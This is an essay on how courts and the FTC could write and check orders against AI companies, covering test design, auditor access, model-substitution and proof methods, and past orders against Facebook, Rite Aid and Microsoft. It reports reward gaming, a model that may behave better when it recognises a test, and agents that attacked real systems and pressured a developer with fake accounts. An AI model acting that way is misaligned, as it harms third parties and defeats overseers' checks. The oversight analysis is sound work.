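A judge can rely on a person to understand the purpose of an order and to fear the penalty for disobeying it. Lemley and Casey (2019) argue in *Remedies for Robots* that because a machine-learning system lacks that common sense and fear, engineers have to translate the order into something the system can learn from.

In one example, engineers were training a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, someone switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone learned that if it was far from the centre, the best way to get there was to leave the circle.

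The same thing could happen with the rewritten clause. If Meta trained its chatbot with the software that grades the test, the chatbot might learn to flirt in ways the software misses, and its score would improve while its conversations stayed bad. Meta should train with a different grader from the one the testers use, and the planted failures should include subtle ones.

Lemley and Casey wrote before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and part of the problem has since become easier. Meta could put the judge's sentence into the system prompt almost word for word, and a modern model would usually follow it sensibly. For example, it would probably allow an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. But it would sometimes fail, and the engineers would still need a test to find out how often.

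### Design and management versions

A judge could write the same duty as a design or management requirement:

| Version | What Meta must do | What the judge checks | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Offer under-18s no romantic characters, and run a separate filter on every reply | The list of characters and the software settings | The general chatbot flirts, and the filter misses it |
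| Management | Test for these conversations before each release, file the results, and have a named executive approve the release | The filed results and the signature | Meta finds a high failure rate and releases the chatbot anyway |
| Performance | Pass the two tests in the rewritten clause | The number of failed conversations | The definition or the grader misses the conversations that do harm |

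The design version is the easiest to enforce and could take effect within days. It would also stop the most obvious failures, since a character sold as a virtual girlfriend will fail almost every time. The management version is nearly as easy to enforce. The performance version addresses the harm most directly, but it costs the most to draft and run.

In August 2026 Biedscheid had no measured failure rate in his decree on which to base a limit. He could still have banned romantic characters at once and ordered Meta to measure the rate for six months. Meta could easily have met a limit of 1 in 10,000 if the measured rate had been 1 in 50,000. If it had been 1 in 500, the same limit would probably have forced Meta to turn off its chatbots for New Mexico's teenagers, and the judge could have decided whether he wanted that before ordering it.

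## Checking that a model complies

The rewritten clause for Meta depends on outside testers being able to use ordinary teenage accounts and draw a fair sample of real conversations. Meta controls access to both, and to almost everything else testers might want to see. A court can order Meta to give them access to some or all of this, and which breaches they can find depends on what the order covers.

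### Five levels of access

Here is what each level would add for someone checking the chatbot clause:

| Access | What a checker can establish | A breach it would catch | A breach it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public use | How the deployed system answers the checker's own accounts | The app offers a "virtual girlfriend" to an account registered to a 14-year-old | A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations |
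| Developer interface | How the model answers thousands of questions | The model often agrees to romantic role-play with a user who says she is 14 | Meta has switched off a filter in its own apps |
| Production logs | What the system told real users | A filter stopped working for a week | The failures are in conversations that Meta did not log |
| Model weights and training records | How the model behaves in any test, and what Meta says it trained on | Meta trained the chatbot on the secret test conversations | Meta's apps run a different version |
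| Staff and internal documents | What the company knew and decided | An executive approved a release after a failed test | A fault that nobody at Meta has noticed |

Testers can check a model through public use without the company's help. Offlimits needed only one photograph and one request to disprove xAI's claim about Grok. But testers see only the answers their own accounts get, and other people may get different ones. Hsu described this problem in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, an article about three researchers studying what chatbots tell voters. The researchers said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

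A developer interface lets outside software send requests straight to a model, so a checker can ask 30,000 questions without typing each one into an app. But the company's own app may add instructions and filters that the interface leaves out.

Logs are the best evidence of what happened to real users, but only if the checker searches the right ones. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts,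 had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

Those were internal records, not customers' conversations, but a monitor reading customer logs could make the same mistake. The order should require the company to list every place it keeps logs before anyone starts searching.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (filters that sort content), which affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. Interviewing staff would not have revealed the gap at the time because the company had not noticed it, but a routine check that the classifier was producing results might have revealed it.

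A checker who has the model's weights can run any test in private and repeat it. Training records should show whether a company used forbidden data, as in RealPage's case, but the company writes those records. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that rules based on the computing power used in training rely on developers' own reports. They propose replacing trust in those reports with a cryptographic method.

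Staff and documents can reveal how a company reached its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts and other internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. Even a review of documents can catch mistakes. In a later review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". The survey was part of Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it in Anthropic's report inadequate, and relied partly on its own tests of the model.

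### An election test and the wrong interface

In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven AI products answered questions about the US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

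In the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results through Claude's website.

If so, Anthropic's objection makes little difference to the result, but it could matter a great deal in a contempt hearing. Suppose an order required "Claude" to answer at least 90% of voting questions correctly. Anthropic could argue that "Claude" means the chatbot on its website, and the state could argue that it includes the model that other companies build into their products. Both readings are reasonable, so a judge might find a fair ground of doubt about what the order covered. The order should instead name the product, account type, settings and interface.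 If it also covers the developer interface, it should set a separate test for that.

The nonprofit could also have asked the same questions through both interfaces and published the results for each. If Claude were wrong a third of the time on one interface and 23% of the time on the other, a test using 400 separate questions on each would detect the difference nearly 90% of the time.

An article in the Las Vegas Sun described an earlier test with the same problem. In 2024, about 50 experts rated half of five models' answers to election questions inaccurate. That test also used developer interfaces, which the article acknowledged do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots.

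### Is the public using the model that passed?

Even if the order names the right product, the company could test one model and serve another, perhaps by accident. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar problem between countries, which may want to verify that their rivals evaluate the risks of powerful models before releasing them widely.

The simplest check requires access to the company's servers. The checker uses a standard formula to compute a short code, called a hash, for both the weights file and the file on the public servers. If even one weight has changed, the hashes will almost certainly differ. Matching hashes do not show that the system prompt and filters are the same, so the checker needs to compare those separately. A mismatch may be harmless, because companies often compress a model to run it more cheaply, but then someone has to test the compressed version.

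An outside checker can see only the model's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets two goals for a test that detects whether a provider has substituted a different model. The test should rarely accuse an honest provider or miss a real substitution, and it should still work if the provider tries to defeat it.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one such test. In simplified form, it works like this:

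1. The checker sends a question to the public service and gets one answer.
2. The checker sends the same question 99 times to a trusted copy of the model.
3. Software scores all 100 answers by how predictable their words are to the trusted copy, and ranks them.
4. The checker repeats this with many questions. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank from 1 to 100. If its answers keep landing near one end, the service is probably running something else.

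The paper deals only with models whose weights anyone can download, because the checker needs a trusted copy. For a private model, a court would have to order the company to give the monitor supervised access to a trusted copy.

Honest differences in settings also make compliance harder to check. A provider may use a different temperature or system prompt, which makes all its answers look slightly unusual. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that looks for individual answers that remain unusual at every temperature, which suggests that another model wrote them. The researchers tried it on 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services. They found that competing tests that made the same allowance for honest settings had no power to detect a provider that used a substitute model for 10% of 200 requests, or about 20 answers. At 1%, about two answers would come from the substitute,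 and there would be a 13% chance that none did.

A company may also have good reasons to use several models. ChatGPT already combines several, so a court order should list every model that may answer users and require tests of each.

False alarms also become more likely as tests are repeated. If a monitor ran a test every month with a 1% false-alarm rate, a compliant company would have an 11% chance of failing at least once in a year and a 91% chance over a 20-year FTC order. A failed test is therefore weak grounds for a fine, though it is a good reason to inspect the servers.

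### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography could eventually provide much stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at several universities and companies. The provider first publishes a commitment, a file that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to each reply, which anyone with the commitment can use to check that those weights produced the reply. If the monitor records the commitment during the safety test, later proofs show whether the public is getting the model that was tested.

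The overhead of proving every reply is still far too high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported a per-chip overhead of about 72 times normal operation, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, a large Meta model with downloadable weights. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

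Proving only a sample would be much more realistic. The prototype handles about 110 tokens a second on one chip. The rewritten clause's sample contains 111,000 conversations. If each were a single request of 1,024 tokens, proving them all would take about 12 days on one chip, and the proofs would fill about two terabytes. Longer conversations would take more time and storage. The monitor would also have to choose the sample after the replies had gone out, so that the company did not know in advance which replies it would have to prove.

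That would require Meta to reproduce each calculation exactly, which ordinary servers do not guarantee because of the rounding differences described earlier. FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal protocol whose properties the team proved with a computer proof checker, and the running code. There is also some doubt about the software itself, because Anthropic does not promise that all three match, so people still have to compare them.

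*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes an approach that was about 15 times faster than the best earlier proof method on a small model, though with weaker guarantees. None of these methods shows that a reply is safe. If a chatbot called a 14-year-old its girlfriend, a proof would show only that the approved model had produced the reply.

### Volkswagen's two kinds of driving

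A checker can test the right system and still get a misleading result if the system behaves differently during tests. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met US emissions limits in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

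The researchers had found the gap but not its cause. Volkswagen told regulators there were technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but California's air regulator tested some of the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Regulators were refusing to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models by the time the company admitted, in September 2015, that its software recognised laboratory tests and ran the full emissions controls only during them.

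An AI order should have the monitor compare a model's results in tests with its results in ordinary use, and require the company to explain any large difference. The regulators got the truth because they could keep new cars off the market. A judge could similarly delay a new model's release until the company had explained the difference.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests. A language model may learn to recognise safety tests without anyone intending it, which makes the results harder to interpret.

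The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered the problem while investigating one of its own tests. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action by agents against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. In one case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its developer into accepting it.

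AISI then replayed the scenario with several models. It reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may have behaved better because they thought they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations could be partly true. Counting how often a model mentions a test will not settle the question, since a model can recognise a test without saying so, or mention it and behave no differently.

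This also affects how much a court can rely on a test that finds no misconduct. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. That is encouraging, but a judge would want to know whether the models had recognised the tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

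A chatbot that fails less often when it detects a test could appear to meet a numerical limit that it exceeds in ordinary use. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 ordinary conversations but once in 100,000 when it detects a test, and it detects nine tests in ten. Its measured failure rate would be about 1 in 9,200, roughly a ninth of the rate in ordinary use.

### Unannounced tests and real conversations

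Unannounced tests help with part of this problem. If the monitor uses ordinary accounts and gives no notice, the company cannot prepare for the day of the test. Questions based on real conversations also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. The order should expressly let testers open accounts with invented names and ages, because a company's terms of use may forbid this. But testers still write the questions, and they cannot legally try to provoke some failures, as xAI's lawyers pointed out in Amsterdam about child abuse images.

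A sample of real conversations avoids both difficulties, since the users are not testing anything. It also includes kinds of conversation that no tester thought of. But sampling real conversations compromises users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, sex lives and families, and they do not expect a court's monitor to read what they wrote. Removing names only partly helps, because a teenager who mentions her school, her sport and her mother's job may still be easy to identify. The conversation may also include details about her friends and relatives, who never agreed to share them.

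Courts have already ordered companies to hand over such records. In late 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against it. A monitor would need far fewer conversations, and under the rewritten clause and the error rates assumed earlier, people would read only about 120 of the 111,000 in each sample, or roughly 360 a year.

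The order could limit the harm further by having the reviewers work on Meta's computers, forbidding copies, and requiring Meta to delete the sample once any dispute is over. Meta would still have to keep some conversations longer than users expect. The monitor would also depend on Meta for the data, much as Guidehouse depended on Meta for impression counts. To reduce that dependence, the monitor could choose conversations at random from a complete list of reference numbers and compare the list's length with Meta's other usage records.

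Reading a few hundred conversations a year seems reasonable to detect a rare and serious harm to children. It would be harder to justify for a minor breach that testers could easily find with their own accounts.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the best recent examples of outsiders checking an AI company's safety claims. The reviews were voluntary, so Anthropic chose what access to give METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions).

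The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its feedback.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They placed less weight on its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

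Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. One likely reason is that they had only Anthropic's own account, so they could easily have missed a problem that the company had overlooked or left out. The methods for studying such risks are also immature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught their models to do well on those tests. Better access would help reviewers find problems missing from a company's account, but their methods would still be immature.

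METR's access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, shows what more data can add to an assessment. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.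 If a court order had set that threshold, a judge would have had to decide whether the models had crossed it.

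## Outside assessors under Federal Trade Commission orders

Anthropic could have refused to let METR review its safety claims, but a company under an FTC order must often have an outside assessor review its compliance programme every two years. The company still hires and pays the assessor, and under the orders of the early 2010s it could also decide much of what the assessor checked.

### How an FTC technology order works

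The usual design goes back to a 2002 case against Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac, according to IAPP's *Technical Safeguards in FTC Settlements*, a white paper from an association of privacy professionals. The most useful critique of how it worked in practice comes from a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, Megan Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*. She studied the orders against Google and Facebook, which worked like this:

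1. The company sets up a written programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, with controls that suit its size and the sensitivity of its data.
2. Every two years it hires an independent professional to assess the programme.
3. It sends the first assessment to the FTC. Facebook had to send later ones only if the agency asked.
4. If the FTC thinks the company has violated the order, it refers the case to the Justice Department, which can sue for civil penalties. The FTC can sue by itself if the department declines or does nothing for 45 days.

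In a civil penalty case, the government has to show only that a violation is more likely than not, which is an easier standard than the clear and convincing evidence a court needs for contempt. It doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered harm. But, as Gray points out, the government would still have to prove that a programme was not reasonably designed, and people disagree about what is reasonable.

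Each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. At the 2018 maximum of $41,484 per violation, a company that hired its assessor 100 days late could owe about $4.1 million. A vendor contract without the required privacy pledge might count as only one violation.

### Assessments and audits

Most of these reviews tested very little, although people often call them audits. Gray quotes a security expert's example in which an assessor checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to open an account with a weak one.

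The same difference would matter for New Mexico's chatbot clause. An assessor could confirm that Meta has a rule against romantic role-play with minors and trains its staff on it, while an auditor would open an account for an invented 14-year-old and test how the chatbot responds.

Google and Facebook both chose attestations, in which management makes statements about its own programme and the assessor gives an opinion on them. Another expert whom Gray quotes compared a similar kind of certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Google's assessor evaluated seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. The evidence included a published privacy policy and a form for managers to fill in when a privacy problem came up. The public version of the 2012 assessment was 22 pages long and covered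 Google's services from email to YouTube.

Gray worked from heavily redacted copies, so the assessors may have done more than she could see. She also thinks an attestation can work almost as well as an audit if its criteria are detailed enough, but the company selects the criteria. She notes that most FTC privacy cases have involved problems the company overlooked or did not properly disclose, and management is unlikely to mention those problems in its own statements.

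### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook settled with the FTC in 2011, and the order became final in 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much user data it gave to outsiders, or what it did to check their privacy protections, according to EPIC, a privacy group whose complaint had helped start the case. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor. In a letter that EPIC (2018) obtained, Facebook said it defined its privacy programme by nine assertions, supported by 61 controls.

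Between 2014 and 2016 Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through an outside developer's app. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". Facebook's executives had learned of the problem in December 2015, but CBS News reported that it was unclear whether they told PwC.

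If they did not, PwC had little chance of finding out from management's statements, and if they did, PwC apparently saw no reason to change its conclusion. Gray cites the account in the *Guardian* of a former Facebook employee, who said he had tried in 2011 and 2012 to persuade executives to use the company's contractual right to audit app developers. An assessor who read the contracts would have found that right, and one who asked for the results of the audits might have learned how rarely Facebook used it.

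In emails published by EPIC (2018), FTC staff complained that PwC's 2015 assessment failed to show how the privacy programme dealt with companies Facebook had bought, and they raised similar concerns about the 2017 assessment. These concerns were sensible, but they were about acquisitions rather than app developers. The agency reopened its investigation in March 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica story broke.

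### The $5 billion penalty and a stronger assessor

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, and a court approved the settlement in 2020. If a judge had counted each of the 87 million users as one violation, the maximum penalty at the 2018 rate would have been about $3.6 trillion. The actual penalty, which also covered other conduct, came to about $57 per user. Multiplying the maximum fine per violation by the number of users is therefore a poor way to predict what a company will pay.

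Twitter paid much less, $150 million, in 2022 over a practice that the government said violated a 2011 order. It had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to target advertising. The practice affected more than 140 million users, so the payment came to about a dollar per user.

The 2019 settlement also changed the assessor's job, which now required gathering facts, taking samples and running tests rather than relying mainly on what management said. Facebook still paid the assessor, but the FTC could approve or remove the assessor. The assessor also had to report every quarter to a privacy committee of Facebook's board.

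In 2023 the FTC announced that the new assessor had identified "several gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme, which the agency considered serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. The findings suggest that the redesign helped, though the assessor was also applying a more demanding order. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the gaps were because the FTC blacked out many of the details, as MediaPost's *FTC Seeks To Prohibit Facebook From Harnessing Minors' Data* reported.

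Another FTC allegation shows how much easier a precise promise is to check. In 2018 Facebook promised to stop giving an app a user's private data if the user had not opened the app for 90 days. According to the FTC, some apps kept their access until mid-2020. Anyone with the access logs could test this by comparing the date a user last opened an app with the date the app last received that user's data.

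### Three years of argument over changing the order

In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the 2020 order. The changes would bar Meta (formerly Facebook) from profiting from the data of users under 18, with some exceptions. Meta also could not release a new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme had no material gaps or weaknesses. The law firm Kelley Drye objected, in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, that this condition would make the assessor "the master of all new launches".

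The objection is fair because the assessor would decide what counted as a material gap. The rewritten chatbot clause would also block a release, but only if more than 20 of 3,000 test conversations failed, so Meta would know the limit in advance.

Meta accused the FTC of usurping Congress's authority and challenged its power to change the order. In March 2024 a federal appeals court refused to pause the agency's proceeding, finding that none of Meta's constitutional arguments was likely to succeed, as Mehrotra (2024) reported. The FTC decided that it had the power to modify the order in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024).

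In May 2025 the same appeals court revived another part of Meta's challenge. It held that a trial judge still had jurisdiction over enforcement of the 2020 settlement because the settlement was a court order with the detailed terms attached, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2025). The government replied that Meta had settled knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, according to a filing quoted in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer argued at a hearing on 12 November 2026 that only the judge could change the settlement.

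There was apparently no decision by early December, more than three and a half years after the FTC's proposal. AI companies replace their models several times in that period, so an order that the agency must keep tightening would usually be out of date.

The 2020 order may still apply to new products. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI chatbots to personalise advertising. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), a letter from 36 organisations, argued that this conflicted with the order. But the order covers privacy, so it would not help much with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

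State courts have also punished Meta over the same events. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, including about its investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). The judge awarded $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty.

### Security orders after LabMD

The Eleventh Circuit's 2018 ruling for LabMD forced the FTC to write its data security orders differently. In early 2020 the head of its consumer protection bureau described three main changes, as Pub K Group's *FTC Points to Three Key Changes* reported:

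- **Specific safeguards.** The orders still require a comprehensive security programme, but they also list measures such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption.
- **Stronger assessors.** Assessors must identify the evidence for their conclusions and keep their documents for the FTC, which can approve or reject them.
- **Responsible executives.** The board receives the written programme, and a senior officer certifies compliance every year.

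The first change addresses the problem in *LabMD*, because the FTC can point to a sentence that requires encryption. But the general duty to be reasonable still covers anything the list leaves out, and a judge could find that duty as vague as before.

### What the Rite Aid order required

The FTC applied the same approach to an AI system in December 2023, when it settled with the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system alerted staff when it matched a customer to a photograph on its watchlist, and staff followed, searched or threw out customers because of these alerts. The FTC alleged that thousands of matches were wrong, and that errors were more likely in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed, and that it had run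 only a pilot in a limited number of stores (The HIPAA Journal's *FTC Prohibits Rite Aid from Using Facial Technology System for Surveillance*).

The order banned facial recognition in Rite Aid's shops for five years. After that, the company could use it only under a monitoring programme with about 40 technical requirements, by the count in the National Law Review's *FTC Settlement with Rite Aid Mandates AI System Assessment*. These are the main ones:

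| Subject | What Rite Aid had to do | What the order left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | Assess in writing, before use, how wrong matches could hurt customers | How much risk is acceptable |
| Accuracy | Test before use and at least once a year, in conditions close to real use | How many false matches are too many |
| Bias | Check whether errors fall more heavily on people of a particular race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age or disability, alone or in combination | How big a difference matters |
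| Staff | Train everyone who operates the system, every year | Whether the training works |
| Complaints | Confirm receipt within seven days and give a full answer within 30 | Very little |
| Shutdown | Stop using the system if Rite Aid cannot control the risks | Who decides that it cannot |

Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* (2024) describes the programme as "process-based", which makes it a management requirement. For example, suppose the system watched 100,000 customers a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, producing 100 false alerts a day, or about 36,500 a year. Under the accuracy clause, Rite Aid could have run its yearly test, recorded an accuracy of 99.9% and kept using the system. The FTC could have argued that 36,500 false alerts were too many, but the order contained no number to support that argument.

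A less obvious weakness of the bias clause is that a company would find less bias if it tested fewer people. DLA Piper's *Ensuring ethical AI* (2024) summarises the clause as a duty to find and correct "statistically significant" biases, and significance depends on the number of people tested. Suppose the system wrongly flags 1% of white customers and 1.2% of Black customers. In a test of 1,000 people from each group, that is about 10 errors against 12, which could easily be chance. In a test of 100,000 from each group, it is 1,000 against 1,200, which could not easily be chance. The Meta housing settlement avoided this problem by limiting the size of the difference between groups.

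The shutdown clause is the strongest term because it can end the use of a system without a new order. It would clearly apply in an extreme case, such as a system that was wrong half the time and could not be repaired. In a closer case, Rite Aid would first have decided whether it could control the risks, and the FTC would then have had to prove that decision wrong.

The order also provided for an outside assessor only for information security, not for the facial-recognition programme, so Rite Aid would have tested its own system for bias. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya seems to have considered this a gap, because he warned that companies in future cases should "be ready to accept the appointment of an independent assessor", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*.

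Rite Aid went bankrupt twice and closed its last stores in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left, so nobody is likely to find out how these clauses would have worked.

### Orders to delete a model

Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs and videos it had collected for the system, along with any models or algorithms derived from them. It had 45 days to destroy the images and 60 days to identify the outside companies that had received them and tell those companies to do the same. In 2021 the FTC had imposed a similar duty on Everalbum, a photo app it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. By early 2024 the law firm Perkins Coie thought the remedy was becoming standard.

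The reasoning is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. If it deleted only the photographs, it would still have a model that had learned to recognise faces from them.

Deletion is one of the more specific duties a court or agency can impose on an AI company. An assessor can look for the files, although copies may survive in backups or with customers. Checking is harder when the company has used one model to build another. A company that trained a small model on a large model's answers and then deleted the large one could argue that the small model was never trained on the forbidden data. An order should therefore specify whether "derived from" covers such a model.

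The loss to the company also varies widely. A shop can buy another face-matching system, but a company that trained a large language model on trillions of words would lose the whole model even if only a tiny fraction of those words were unlawfully obtained. A judge might find that disproportionate and order the company to retrain or filter the model instead of deleting it.

The main limitation of deletion in a safety case is that it addresses where the data came from. Deletion would remove a dangerous model, but the company could train another on lawful data and get the same behaviour unless the order also set requirements for the replacement.

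### Rytr and how long an order lasts

FTC orders often run for 20 years on paper. The one against Rytr, a company that sells AI writing tools, lasted about a year.

In September 2024, as part of a set of cases called Operation AI Comply, the FTC accused Rytr of offering a review-writing tool whose "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake customer reviews, Broadband Breakfast reported. The Commission split three to two. Rytr settled, and the final order banned it from offering such a service.

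On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency's two main reasons were that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the agency had to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and seek to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI. The Rytr order was the first it set aside under the plan. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the case in 2024, now chaired the Commission.

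The agency argued that it should not condemn a technology merely because someone could misuse it (Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025)). That is reasonable, since almost any writing tool can produce a fake review. The best reply is in the original complaint, which alleged that Rytr's tool made up details that users had not supplied, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. That volume suggests that many of the reviews did not reflect honest opinions, though it doesn't prove that anyone posted them.

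According to Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), the decision rules out cases that rest mainly on speculation about what users might do. If so, the FTC is now less likely to seek an order over a model that could help someone commit fraud or build a weapon. The reasoning would not protect a company like Rite Aid, whose own staff acted on the false matches.

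The FTC can reopen an order when changed conditions or the public interest require it, but the company has 30 days to object. This makes an order much easier to loosen than to tighten. The FTC is trying to use this power to tighten Meta's order, and Meta's objections have held up the change since 2023. The FTC used the same power to drop Rytr's order. Rytr had no reason to object, and the people who might read fake reviews were not parties to the case.

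A settlement that a judge has entered as a court order is better protected. In 2026 the Justice Department and TikTok agreed to a $400 million settlement over children's privacy that would also have cancelled TikTok's 2019 settlement with the FTC. On 21 September a federal judge refused to approve it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

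## Technical committees and monitors appointed under court judgments

A company under an FTC order hires its own assessor, but a court can place outside experts inside a company and have them report to the government. The best-known attempt to do this with software was the antitrust judgment against Microsoft, parts of which lasted from 2002 to 2011.

### Microsoft's Technical Committee

In 2002 Microsoft settled with the Justice Department and nine states in a case over its Windows monopoly. The *Final Judgment* (2002) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia required Microsoft to let other companies use its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows PCs exchange information with Microsoft's server software. A rival that sold file servers, for example, needed to know exactly how a Windows PC requests a file and what form the reply must take, so Microsoft had to document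 its protocols accurately.

Several other states refused to settle and asked for a special master. eWeek reported that the judge denied their request. The settlement relied on a Technical Committee of three software experts. The government and Microsoft each chose one member, and those two chose the third. Unless both sides agreed to an exception, members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before they joined, and could not work for either for two years after they left.

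Microsoft paid the technical committee's members and gave them a permanent office on its campus. They could interview any employee, copy any document and study the source code. They could also hire staff at Microsoft's expense if the government approved.

The committee reported to the government every six months, but its members could not testify or speak publicly about their work. The government could not use the committee's findings as evidence in an enforcement hearing. If the committee discovered a violation, government lawyers would have had to prove it with other evidence, though they had their own right to inspect the source code. The rule may have made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, but it would seriously hinder enforcement in an AI case, where the test results might be the only evidence of a violation.

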